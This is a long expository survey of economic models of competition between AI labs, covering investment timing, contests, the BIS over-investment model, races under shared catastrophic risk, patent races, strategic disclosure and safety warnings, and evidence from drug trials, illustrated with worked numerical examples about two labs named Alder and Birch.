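With three or more firms, investments can happen at the same time even if none is a reaction to another. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler explain that if coming second is much better than coming third, firms will compete hard for second place, so the second investment will happen early. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to invest even earlier, at a higher cost. If being alone isn't much more profitable than sharing with one other firm, nobody will pay that cost, and two firms will invest together. Researchers found that banks adopted cash machines and grocery stores adopted optical scanners sooner once a rival had, and attributed this to spillovers or information from the earlier adopters. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption alone could produce the same pattern, so several labs that announce data centres in the same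 month are not necessarily responding to one another.

### How much to spend against a committed rival

In the timing game a firm either invests or waits. Labs also choose how much to spend, and economists study this choice with contests, in which spending more raises a firm's chance of winning a prize. In the simplest version, each firm's chance equals its share of everyone's spending. If the prize is worth *V*, Birch spends *x* and Alder spends *y*, Birch's expected profit is

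*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Birch should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. That happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, which gives Birch's best response:

*x* = √(*Vy*) − *y*.

The table shows this response for a prize of 100.

| Alder spends | Birch's best response | Birch's chance of winning | Birch's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
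| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As Alder spends more, Birch's spending rises and then falls. When Alder spends little, Birch can still improve its chance of winning fairly cheaply, so it responds to an increase by spending more. Once Alder spends more than 25, each dollar Birch spends adds so little to its chance that it does better to cut back. Birch drops out only when Alder spends the full value of the prize. *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) shows that this pattern holds for a broad class of contests between two equal firms in which spending has diminishing returns. A firm responds to a rival's increase by raising its own spending if it is outspending the rival, and by lowering it if it is being outspent.

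The curve is nearly flat around its peak. If Alder raises its spending from 25 to 36, an increase of 44%, Birch cuts its own by only 1. When two firms are evenly matched, a large change in one firm's spending therefore produces only a small response from the other, which would make either response hard to find in real data.

### Who gains by committing first

For equally good firms, this flatness removes any reason to commit first. If Alder and Birch choose at the same time, each spends 25 and expects to make 25. If Alder committed to, say, 36 before Birch chose, its chance of winning would rise to 60%, but its expected profit would fall to 24. Dixit (1987) considered such commitments in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, but according to Possajennikov, the result for two equal firms covered only small departures from what they would spend anyway. Possajennikov proved that no commitment of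 any size makes the first firm better off, as long as spending has diminishing returns.

The result changes when one lab is stronger. Suppose each lab's chance of winning now depends on its share of all the machines, and a machine costs Alder 1 and Birch 1.5. If they choose at the same time, Alder buys 24 machines and Birch buys 16. If Alder commits first, it buys 37.5, and Birch cuts back to 12.5.

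| | Alder's machines | Birch's machines | Alder's expected profit | Birch's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 24 | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| Alder commits first | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 6.25 |
| Alder commits first, and Birch comes to think the prize is 200 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 15.5 | −2.8 |

The profits in the last row assume that the prize is really still 100.

In the second row, Alder's commitment clearly deters its rival, but Alder gains only 1.5 after buying 13.5 more machines. The two labs together buy 50 machines instead of 40, so a commitment can deter a rival and still raise the total.

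In the last row, Birch also infers from Alder's willingness to commit a large sum that the prize must be bigger than it thought. If Birch now puts the prize at 200, its best response is about 33 machines, twice what it would have bought had the two labs chosen at the same time. A much smaller revision is enough for the announcement to backfire. If Birch's estimate rises by about 15%, to about 114.5, the deterrent effect disappears. Above that, Birch will buy more than 16 machines, and Alder will have caused escalation.

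Even if Alder is right that the prize is 200, it would rather Birch not know. With 37.5 machines against Birch's 12.5, Alder would expect a profit of 112.5, compared with about 69 if Birch also thinks the prize is worth 200. Funding news is particularly likely to raise Birch's estimate because a high valuation is an opinion about the size of the prize. Birch would learn less about the prize from a contract for machines if it thought Alder had simply been offered a good price.

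A weak lab has the opposite incentive. Dixit found that when two firms are unequal, the favourite commits to more than it otherwise would and the underdog to less. If Birch goes first in the example, it does best to buy about 11 machines instead of 16, and Alder then cuts its order from 24 to about 22, which leaves both labs better off. A lab that is behind and trying to influence the leader should therefore announce a modest investment. If it announces a huge project, it probably wants to impress investors or recruits, or it thinks it is ahead.

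When three equal labs compete, a lab that commits first expects a higher profit than if they all choose together. For a prize of 100, with machines at 1 apiece, each lab buys about 22 machines if they all choose together. If one commits first, it buys 37.5, and the others cut back to 18.75 each. The first lab's expected profit rises from 11.1 to 12.5, and the total number of machines rises from 67 to 75. Dixit's general condition for this advantage is that none of the other firms is more likely than not to win. Each rival then responds to what the first firm does. The contest among leading AI labs probably resembles this case more than a duel.

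These gains come from actual purchases. *Communication and commitment in contests* (Fu, Gürtler and Münster, 2013) models firms that merely announce that they will win and suffer a loss, such as public embarrassment, if they don't. The risk of embarrassment makes winning more valuable to the announcing firm, so it tries harder, and a weaker rival tries a little less. In the contest between Alder and Birch, suppose Alder announces that it will win and would lose 20 from embarrassment if it didn't. It would buy about 27.6 machines instead of 24, and Birch would cut its order from 16 to 15.3. Alder's expected profit would fall from 36 to 29.6, since it would still have a good chance of losing and being embarrassed.

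Fu and colleagues found that such statements can benefit the speaker in two circumstances. If taking part has a fixed cost, a boast can keep the rival out. Suppose each lab must pay 14 to enter. Without the boast, Birch would enter because it expects to make 16 before paying the 14. After the boast, it would expect only about 12.8, so it stays out and Alder wins the prize unopposed. Boasting can also help when only the speaker knows how strong it is. A strong firm is less likely to lose and so expects to pay less for boasting, which may let rivals tell it apart from a weak one. But if the rival already thinks the speaker is probably strong, a weak firm may boast too, to avoid revealing its weakness.

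### The BIS model of the AI boom

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI investment as a contest. In the model, a few firms will end up with most of the market, and each firm can improve its chance of being one of them by investing more. The firms borrow to invest, and they own stakes in one another.

Firms over-invest in the model because each ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals. When Alder spends more, it raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering everyone else's, which benefits Alder but not society. In the simple contest above, all the spending is wasted in this sense, because the prize is the same however much the firms spend. Two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two-thirds and five spend four-fifths. The BIS model is less extreme because investment there also produces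 something useful, so some amount of it is efficient.

The working paper's model is calibrated with company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, firms invest around 1.5 times the efficient amount, and this rises to around three times where demand responds less to price. One likely reason is that extra capacity then attracts few new customers and mostly takes business from competitors.

Borrowing turns over-investment into a financial risk. AI hardware is specialised, so if revenue disappoints and several firms have to sell machines at once, they will get poor prices, and the more they have borrowed, the more they will lose. A larger boom therefore leads to a deeper bust, and committing early for a head start makes a bust both more likely and more severe. One firm's failure could also spread to others through the stakes they hold in each other, especially if a few firms are at the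 centre of the network.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the same kind of model to estimate what the industry keeps after paying for its investment and debts. That surplus falls as firms commit more, and it could turn negative in a scenario where AI disappoints, with productivity falling 50% and some financing withdrawn. According to the report, shortages of power and chips may make firms over-invest further because they sign long contracts to secure future capacity.

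If labs invest because they are competing for a few dominant positions, they probably overinvest by about as much as the BIS estimates. Matching the model to real accounts doesn't test whether that is their motive, because firms that simply expected enormous demand would also have large investments on their books. The annual report says only that the race "may be partly driven" by the belief that a few firms will dominate. The working paper also doesn't measure how one firm reacts to another's announcement.

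A rival that took the risk of a bust seriously could have a reason to hold back, since it could let others build too much and then buy their machines cheaply. This would be a good plan only if the head start it gave up were small and it could raise money during a bust, when lenders would be most cautious.

### A race in which everyone shares the catastrophe

Some people who expect AI to become extremely powerful also think it could cause a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (which first appeared in December 2025), argues that even the risk of a terrible catastrophe would not make firms cautious about answering a rival's investment.

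In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in nearly all work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe, and the players share its value *V*, with the second one getting a fraction *S* that may be close to zero. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whichever of them caused it. Leading and following are then worth

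*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose *I* is 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, *D* is 100, *V* is 60 and the follower gets nothing if the AI is safe. Leading is worth −30 and following is worth −50, so each player would rather lead, even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, leading would be worth −480 and following −500, so leading would still be better by 20.

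Tan derives two thresholds from these equations. Leading beats following when *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], which is 20 in the example. Leading is profitable in itself only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*], which is 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe (a higher *D*) widens this region because it raises only the second threshold. Someone who cared about both players equally would count the catastrophe twice and deploy only if *V* were above 220.

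The paper belongs to the theory of real options, which applies methods for pricing financial options to investments that a firm can delay. That theory usually finds that uncertainty makes waiting valuable, and it includes models of races in which both sides put off investing. Tan lets the value of AGI vary randomly over time, but the two thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so neither the amount of uncertainty nor the value of waiting affects them. Tan leaves it to later research to price the option to wait.

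This omission matters because the model compares leading only with following a rival that deploys now, and leaves out the case where both players wait. If neither deploys in the example, neither loses anything, and both are better off than if one had led at −30. Birch therefore does best to wait if Alder is waiting, and to deploy first if Alder is about to deploy. Both outcomes are stable everywhere in the suicide region, because leading there by definition beats following but loses money. A worse catastrophe also widens the range of values in which mutual waiting is stable, and Tan's comparison removes this deterrent effect.

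Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. When the perceived risks of accelerating exceed the advantage of being first, both may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his the race is under way and a player can assume its opponent will accelerate. They therefore disagree about what each side expects the other to do, and investment announcements can change those expectations. News that Alder has bought enough computing power to deploy next year could move Birch from waiting to racing, even if Birch learns nothing new about the prize or the danger.

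Precise information about timing could also calm a race for a while. Tan considers a case in which each side can reliably verify the other's progress. A leader that knew its rival was years away could put safety first, but a lagging player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system before it lost everything. An announced data centre with a known opening date could have both effects, reassuring a rival at first and alarming it as the date approached.

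Relaxing the assumption that the winner takes everything has little effect unless the follower's share is large. If the follower kept 20% of the value, the threshold for leading would rise only from 20 to about 33. It would reach the social threshold of 220 if the follower kept about 45%.

The assumption that both players suffer equally matters more in practice. If the deploying firm had to forfeit an extra 20 when its AI proved unsafe, its threshold would double from 20 to 40. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2*D* would close the gap, but acknowledges that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If Birch thinks its own AI is 60% likely to be safe and Alder's only 50%, it sees an added benefit in going first, worth 10 when *D* is 100 and 100 when *D* is 1,000. A funding announcement by a lab that others consider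 careless could therefore speed up the rivals that worry most about catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains how firms can end up in a race they all expect to lose from, even without a choice between leading and following. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more speed improves a firm's chance of being first. Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it. Above that number, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that restricting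 resources is therefore not always helpful, especially when there are few firms.

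## How rivals respond to announced research progress

When Alder announces a research result, Birch learns how far Alder has got, whereas a contract for machines shows how much Alder will spend. The result may also help Birch with its own work. Economists have mostly studied how firms respond to a rival's progress in patent races, where the first firm to finish takes the prize.

### When a small lead ends the race

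*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a firm can drive out an equally able rival just by starting slightly earlier. In the paper's first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm working alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both kept going until the discovery would each expect a loss.

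Suppose Alder starts a week before Birch. Once a firm has enough experience, it expects to at least break even over the rest of the race, even against a rival that never quits. Alder reaches that point a week before Birch and will not quit afterwards. Birch, still short of that point, then expects a loss and has to quit. Birch can work this out at the start, so it drops out immediately to avoid wasting money, even though its chance of winning was almost as good as Alder's. If the market had room for two profitable firms, Alder's head start would not drive Birch out.

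The result also depends on Birch being unable to overtake Alder, but Birch might be able to "leapfrog" Alder if the research has stages. Suppose a lab must make a breakthrough and then turn it into a product. Each stage takes a year on average, research costs 40 a year, and the first lab to finish both stages wins 100.

If Alder is alone in the second stage, it expects to spend 40 and win 100, a profit of 60. If both labs are in the second stage, one of them finishes after half a year on average, so each spends 20 for an even chance of 100 and expects to make 30. Suppose Alder has made the breakthrough and Birch hasn't. After half a year on average, either Alder wins or Birch makes the breakthrough too, with equal probability. Birch would spend 20 for an even chance at a position worth 30. That is an expected loss of 5, so Birch quits.

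Before either lab has a breakthrough, each expects to spend 20 for an even chance of making it first. Once one lab succeeds, the other quits and the leader can expect 60. Each lab therefore starts with an expected profit of 10 (half of 60, minus 20), so both compete. A lab that is slightly behind in the first stage can stay in because it might still make the breakthrough first.

Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that everyone learns of a breakthrough as soon as it happens. If Alder could keep its breakthrough secret, Birch would continue its research, and Alder would expect to make 45 instead of 60. Announcing the breakthrough is worth 15 to Alder if Birch believes it. If research cost 25 a year, the announcement would not make Birch quit, because Birch would still expect to make about 6 by continuing from behind. In this example, Birch quits after the announcement only if a year of research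 costs more than a third of the prize.

Birch can also get ahead if Alder learns of Birch's spending only after a delay, because Birch can speed up before Alder responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as this delay shrinks to nothing, the smallest lead becomes decisive again. So a lab that is trying to catch up has a reason not to announce its effort.

### The same breakthrough can discourage or encourage

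In the worked examples above, Birch responded to Alder's lead by staying in the race or quitting, but a lab can also change how hard it works. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added luck to the research in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed.

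*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a race with two breakthroughs, in which the first firm to make the second breakthrough wins the patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and doubling its effort quadruples its costs. The table shows each firm's rate of spending when both know how far the other has got, scaled so that spending is 100 when neither has a breakthrough. The figures come from solving Kocourek's equations for fairly difficult research (0.2 on the paper's scale, which rises with the cost of research and the firms' impatience and falls with the value of the patent).

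| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 100 | 51 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 243 | 449 |

When a rival announces a breakthrough, a firm that has none halves its spending because it has probably lost. A firm that already has one nearly doubles its spending, because the two are now level and either could win with its next success. The same announcement can therefore deter or escalate competition, depending on whether the other firm already has a breakthrough, which the announcing firm may not know.

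An announcement can raise average spending even when it discourages most of the firms that hear it. Suppose Birch assumed that Alder had no breakthrough, and Alder then announces one. Birch cuts its spending by 49 if it has no breakthrough and raises it by 206 if it has one. Birch's expected spending therefore rises if there is more than about a 19% chance that it already has a breakthrough.

Kocourek's model lets firms keep their breakthroughs secret or reveal them in a way that rivals can verify but not learn from. One of the paper's examples is Samsung's video of its folding phone. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that doesn't have one. But if the rival already has one, or makes one later, it will work harder because it knows the race is close. It will also keep its own breakthrough secret, since no firm in the model reveals one after its competitor has. The firm that announced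 then knows less about the race than its rival does.

Firms reveal breakthroughs only when research is hard, because a rival without one will then probably stay without one for a long time. Kocourek expressed the thresholds as the share of the patent's value that a single firm with no competitors would expect to earn. Below 26.3%, firms announce a breakthrough at once, and above 34.8%, they never do. In between, each firm would like the other to announce first, and they announce some of the time.

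### Publishing a half-finished result

A published result usually helps the rival more than Samsung's video would have. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that must decide whether to continue a project and whether to publish its findings so far. Publishing shows the follower that the leader will continue, because it costs a little and a firm about to give up wouldn't bother. It also gives the follower knowledge it can use.

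Suppose the best possible product would earn $100 million for a firm that sold it alone. Two labs, Alder and Birch, each get an early result between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A lab with a result of *x* would, on average, develop a product worth $50(1 + *x*) million. Development costs $40 million. If both labs develop a product, competition reduces each one's revenue to 60% of what it would earn alone.

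If Birch is sure that Alder will continue, Birch expects to earn 0.6 × 50(1 + *x*) million, which covers the $40 million only if its own result, *x*, is at least 1/3. Birch quits if its result is lower. If Alder quits, Birch should always continue.

Suppose Alder publishes its result, and Birch can use it to close half of any gap between them, a spillover of 0.5. If Alder's result is 0.5 and Birch started at 1/6, Birch moves up to 1/3 and continues. Publishing has lowered the minimum starting level Birch needs to continue from 1/3 to 1/6. If Alder's result is 2/3 or more, Birch reaches at least 1/3 even if it started at 0, so nobody quits. Better results help the rival more, which is why a leader may want to keep its best results secret.

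If Alder publishes nothing, Birch has to guess whether Alder has given up or has a result too good to share. The comparison so far assumes instead that Birch would be sure Alder was continuing. Solving Gill's model with these numbers gives a consistent set of guesses and choices. Alder gives up if its result is below about 0.09, publishes if it is between 0.09 and 0.45, and continues in secret if it is higher. Birch should then think it about 86% likely that a silent Alder is continuing, so after silence Birch quits if its own result is below about 0.22. The table shows Alder's expected profit in millions of dollars.

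| Alder's result | Chance that Birch quits if Alder publishes | Alder's profit if it publishes | Alder's profit if it continues in silence | Alder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | −1.5 | −3.9 | Give up |
| 0.15 | 33% | 2.2 | −0.5 | Publish |
| 0.40 | 27% | 9.5 | 8.1 | Publish |
| 0.50 | 17% | 10.0 | 11.6 | Stay silent |
| 0.90 | 0% | 17.0 | 25.3 | Stay silent |

When Alder publishes nothing, Birch quits 22% of the time, whatever Alder's result is. Publishing a result of 0.15 deters Birch, raising that rate to 33%. Alder would have abandoned the project at 0.15 if it couldn't publish. Results of 0.5 or more would encourage Birch, but Alder doesn't publish them. An observer who saw only the results that leaders publish would therefore see deterrence every time, but would be wrong to conclude that publishing a better result would deter rivals even more.

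How much a rival can learn makes a large difference. If Birch could close only a fifth of the gap, Alder would publish every result it intended to pursue, however good. If Alder published nothing, Birch would then infer that Alder had given up and would always continue.

Gill found four patterns, depending on development cost and the strength of competition. In the table, the number after each cost is the share of its revenue each lab keeps if both finish.

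| Case | Example | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, competition not too strong | $20 million, 0.6 | Always continues and publishes nothing | Always continues |
| Medium cost, weak competition | $40 million, 0.6 | Drops poor results, publishes middling ones and hides very good ones unless spillovers are low | Is more likely to quit if the leader publishes |
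| Medium cost, strong competition | $40 million, 0.5 | Always continues and publishes nothing | Assumes that the leader is continuing, and often quits |
| High cost | $70 million, 0.6 | Drops poor results and publishes the rest | Quits if the leader publishes |

When competition is strong and costs are medium, the leader doesn't need to publish anything. In the example, Birch quits if its result is below 0.6, simply because it knows Alder has a head start and will use it. An announcement could only help Birch. When costs are high, no result is good enough to encourage Birch, because two firms could not both cover their costs even with excellent products. Gill found a second possible outcome when costs are high and competition is strong, in which the leader says nothing and the follower quits anyway.

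Each firm in the model makes a single decision, so Alder can't publish part of its result now and more later. Boeing did something like that with its 7E7 aircraft. Gill cites a January 2003 press release in which Boeing described the plane's new name as a signal of its commitment to build it. Boeing released further technical details as development progressed. A lab that can announce its commitment while revealing very little has less reason to fear spillovers.

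### A warning that also reveals progress

In Gill's model, a leader publishes to discourage its rival. Ding considers a lab that speaks for another reason, to warn people about a danger. The warning contains no technical instructions or test scores, but a rival can still infer something about the lab's progress because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced models.

Suppose an AI lab, Alder, finds evidence that its model is dangerous, and its rival Birch is deciding whether to speed up. Alder is "advanced" if it has passed a milestone but Birch could still catch up. Birch gains 10 from speeding up if Alder is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way it loses 3, plus another 1 if the danger is confirmed, because rushing could then lead to an accident that would hurt Birch too. Without any news, Birch puts the chance that Alder is advanced at 20% and keeps its planned pace.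 Of labs that find evidence of danger, 60% are advanced. After a warning, Birch comes out ahead by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that Alder is advanced is above 40%.

Alder gains 1.4 from warning people, partly because they can then protect themselves against an accident that would also hurt Alder. If Birch speeds up, Alder loses 2 if Alder is advanced and 1 if it isn't. Preparing a warning reduces Alder's payoff by between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely.

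If Birch ignored all warnings, advanced labs and other labs would be equally willing to issue them. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and Birch would want to speed up. If Birch sped up after every warning, an advanced lab would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by issuing one, so it would stay silent. All warnings would then come from other labs, and Birch would have no reason to speed up. In the only stable outcome, Birch speeds up after half of warnings, and advanced labs stay silent often enough that 40% of warnings come from them, which leaves Birch indifferent between speeding up and not.

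The table compares this with a benefit of 2.8, which Alder might get if a government rewarded labs for warnings.

| | Benefit of 1.4 | Benefit of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn after finding a danger | 8% | 16% |
| Other labs that warn after finding a danger | 18% | 36% |
| All dangerous findings that lead to a warning | 12% | 24% |
| Warnings after which Birch speeds up | 50% | 100% |
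| All dangerous findings after which Birch speeds up | 6% | 24% |
| Birch's belief that a lab that warns is advanced | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the benefit doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of times Birch speeds up, yet Birch's belief about the labs that warn stays at exactly 40%. An official who checked whether the warnings were accurate, or came from more advanced labs than before, would find no change and miss the faster race. The belief stays constant because the model has one rival with one known cost of speeding up. Ding shows that if rivals' costs vary, the belief rises a little as the benefit grows, but by less than if rivals didn't respond.

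A warning can reduce the risk of an accident even if it leads the rival to speed up. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, would each lose 25 in an accident. A warning from Alder lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but Birch raises it by 4 points if it speeds up after a confirmed danger. If Birch speeds up after half of the warnings, each warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average. If it speeds up after all of them, each warning raises the risk by 1 point. The 3-point reduction alone is worth 0.75 to Alder. An outside reward of 0.65 would raise Alder's benefit to 1.4, and a reward of 2.05 would raise it to 2.8. The reward that lowers the risk most is only 0.3.

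In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if Alder gets no outside reward for them. Alder spends resources preparing a warning and may lose some of its lead, so it would warn only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely. Warnings would no longer be guaranteed to reduce the risk if a faster race mostly endangered outsiders, because Alder would not count their losses.

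Labs could also warn defenders confidentially. Suppose Alder can choose either route, and a confidential report is worth 1.2 to it, compared with 1.4 for a public warning, because it reaches fewer people. Some advanced labs then switch to confidential reports, and Birch speeds up after only 10% of public warnings instead of 50%. Labs report about 25% of dangerous findings instead of 12%. The lower response rate is enough to discourage advanced labs from warning publicly, because even a small chance of pursuit makes a confidential report equally attractive to them.

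All of this assumes that Birch can verify the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines labs whose warnings rivals may distrust. A lab that shares only the evidence that makes a danger look worse can undermine trust in that evidence. Rivals will give a warning the most weight only if they are close to verifying the danger themselves, which probably means they are not far behind. The rivals most likely to believe a warning may therefore also be the ones best placed to speed up. Labs in that model that fear losing their place in the race can also set the level of risk at which they act too high, so even convincing warnings fail to produce joint action on safety.

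Real warnings often contain more information than Ding's. For example, Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview came with test scores, so rivals could learn about Anthropic's progress directly.

### Whether the rival can still catch up

Ding's warnings speed up the rival only because the rival can still challenge the sender's lead. The table shows how Birch's response changes if an advanced Alder is too far ahead to catch. It assumes the same costs as before, and that Birch puts the chance that Alder is advanced at 20% before any news and 60% after a verified warning.

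| | Value of speeding up if Alder is advanced | Value if it isn't | Birch's expected gain from speeding up, no news | Expected gain after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch can still catch an advanced Alder | 10 | 0 | −1.2 | 2 |
| An advanced Alder is out of reach | 0 | 5 | 0.8 | −2 |

If Birch can catch up, Alder's warning makes it speed up when it would otherwise have kept its pace. If Birch can't catch up, the warning makes it stop when it would otherwise have sped up, hoping that Alder hadn't got far. An advanced Alder therefore has an extra reason to issue a warning if it would deter Birch, and a reason to stay quiet if Birch can catch up.

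Ding places other recent models on the deterrence side. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the sender has pulled further ahead, and find that firms disclose them when deterrence is the stronger effect. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025) models a leader that announces a pending patent application to influence what its follower sells and researches. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) tests whether a rival's strength determines its response in drug development.

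Some leads are only partly contestable. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a follower that chooses both how long to continue and whether to pursue a risky line of research. The follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead. Before then, it switches to the risky approach, even one with a very low expected return, because a gamble might let it catch up when steady work would not. News of a growing lead can therefore change what a rival works on before it changes how much the rival spends. Birch might keep the same budget but move its best researchers to a long shot.

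Contestability also depends on the rival's position as much as the sender's. Alder may know that it is six months from finishing, but whether Birch can catch up depends on unpublished work that only Birch can see. A lab that announces progress to deter a rival therefore has to guess whether the rival can catch up, which determines whether the announcement will work.

### News that something is possible

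So far, both firms have known that they could succeed if they worked long enough. In real research, firms may not know whether a problem has a solution. A rival's success is then good news as well as bad, because it shows that the problem can be solved.

Suppose Birch and a rival lab are working on a problem that Birch thinks is equally likely to be solvable or impossible. If it is solvable, a lab takes a year on average to solve it. Solving it first is worth 100, and research costs 30 a year. If both labs would announce a solution immediately and neither has done so after five months, Birch should think the problem only 30% likely to be solvable. Another year of research is then worth about 30 to Birch, the same as its cost, so Birch is about to quit.

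If Alder now announces a solution, Birch knows that the problem is solvable but has lost the chance to be first. Suppose a second solution would still be worth 40. Leaving aside how Alder might respond, a year's work is worth 40 to Birch, so Birch continues. If the same news had come on the first day, it would have lowered the value of a year's work from 50 to 40. In this simple example, a rival's success encourages Birch if the share of the prize left for second place is greater than the probability Birch had given to the problem being solvable. The same announcement would therefore encourage a lab that had doubts and discourage one that was confident.

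OpenAI rushed to work on the Navier–Stokes problem after it heard rumours of a breakthrough. This is how a lab with doubts might act, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) examines whether firms would want to announce research progress. In its model, a project has a first stage that may be impossible and a second stage that firms can certainly finish in time. A firm that announces a solution to the first stage collects a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to start the second stage too. If both firms have solved the first stage when one announces, they split the reward.

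Firms that solve the first stage early announce it, because their rival still has good reason to keep working and hiding the solution would risk the reward for little gain. A firm that finds nothing for long enough quits. Firms that solve the stage later therefore keep quiet, because their rival is close to quitting and silence may persuade it to do so. The economist Jay Pil Choi had earlier concluded that one firm's success in an uncertain first stage always helps its rival by showing that the problem is easier than it seemed. But Song and Zhao point out that firms in Choi's model can't hide their success, and firms that can hide it do so when the news would encourage the rival most.

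Song and Zhao found that a single firm may be more likely than two competing firms to finish a whole project when the project's first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive. With two firms, each worries that it has fallen behind and gives up too early.

### Why labs publish progress that helps their rivals

If rivals were the only audience, firms would often have good reason to say nothing. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015) found that a firm deciding on its own whether to share private information before a contest always does better to keep it private. Firms can still form an industry-wide agreement to share if the prize's value to each firm is independent of its value to the others, and they then spend less on average. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) found that very large rewards for winning can discourage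 firms from disclosing early breakthroughs. That is a reason to expect secrecy in AI, where investors talk of enormous prizes, so the amount that labs publish needs another explanation.

Some firms may want their rivals to work harder. Gill cites research by De Fraja (1993), in which a firm that loses a patent race still benefits from the winner's discovery. Such a firm may share what it knows to help its rival finish sooner. An AI lab might do this if it expected to earn more from using a cheaper method, whoever invented it, than from inventing it first.

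Firms often announce research progress to persuade investors. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models firms that disclose part of what they know to credibly signal to financial markets how promising their research is, even though this also gives rivals useful knowledge.

Suppose a lab needs to raise $100 million and would be worth $1 billion with the money. Investors who can't distinguish it from weaker labs value it at $500 million and demand a 20% share, so its owners keep a stake worth $800 million. If the lab publishes a result that only a strong lab could have produced, rivals learn from it and reduce the lab's value to $940 million. Investors now accept 10.6%, and the owners keep $840 million. The owners gain from publishing as long as helping rivals reduces the lab's value by less than $100 million.

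A competitor that sees a lab publish impressive results shortly before a funding round shouldn't assume that the lab considers its lead safe, because the lab may need the money more than it needs to keep the results secret.

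## Evidence from drug and patent races

Drug development is a good place to test these models because regulators make firms disclose much of their progress. Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks safety, phase II uses a few hundred patients to test whether the drug works, and phase III tests it in thousands. In the United States, companies have to register most phase II and phase III trials in a public database when the trials begin, so researchers can see what a firm did with its own drugs after a rival's announcement.

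A rival's announcement can change a firm's plans by discouraging it, showing that a project is feasible, or giving it a chance to learn for free. Suppose that Alder and Birch are now drug companies, and Alder reports a good result. Birch may be discouraged because Alder will probably reach the market first. It may be encouraged because the result shows that this kind of drug can work. Or it may wait for Alder's next trial, which will show it for free what it would otherwise have to pay to find out. Birch slows down if it is discouraged or if it waits, but it expects to lose only if it is discouraged.

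### Strong rivals and weak rivals

Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used project-level clinical trial records to study how firms responded when a rival disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial. Firms cut their investment in the same therapeutic area (a group of related diseases) if the rival was strong and raised it if the rival was weak. The response also depended on the firm's own strength and on how relevant the disclosure was to its work.

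A rival's announcement could lead a firm to continue or to stop, even if the firm drew the same scientific lesson each time. Suppose Birch thinks its drug has a 30% chance of working and would earn 100 if it did. The trial costs 28, so Birch expects a profit of 2 and goes ahead. Alder then announces a trial of a similar drug, and Birch raises its estimate of the chance of success to 40%. If Alder is a weak competitor that would take only 15 of the 100, Birch's expected revenue rises from 30 to 34, and it has more reason to continue. If Alder is a strong competitor that would take 40, Birch's expected revenue falls to 24, which is less than the cost of the trial, and it stops.

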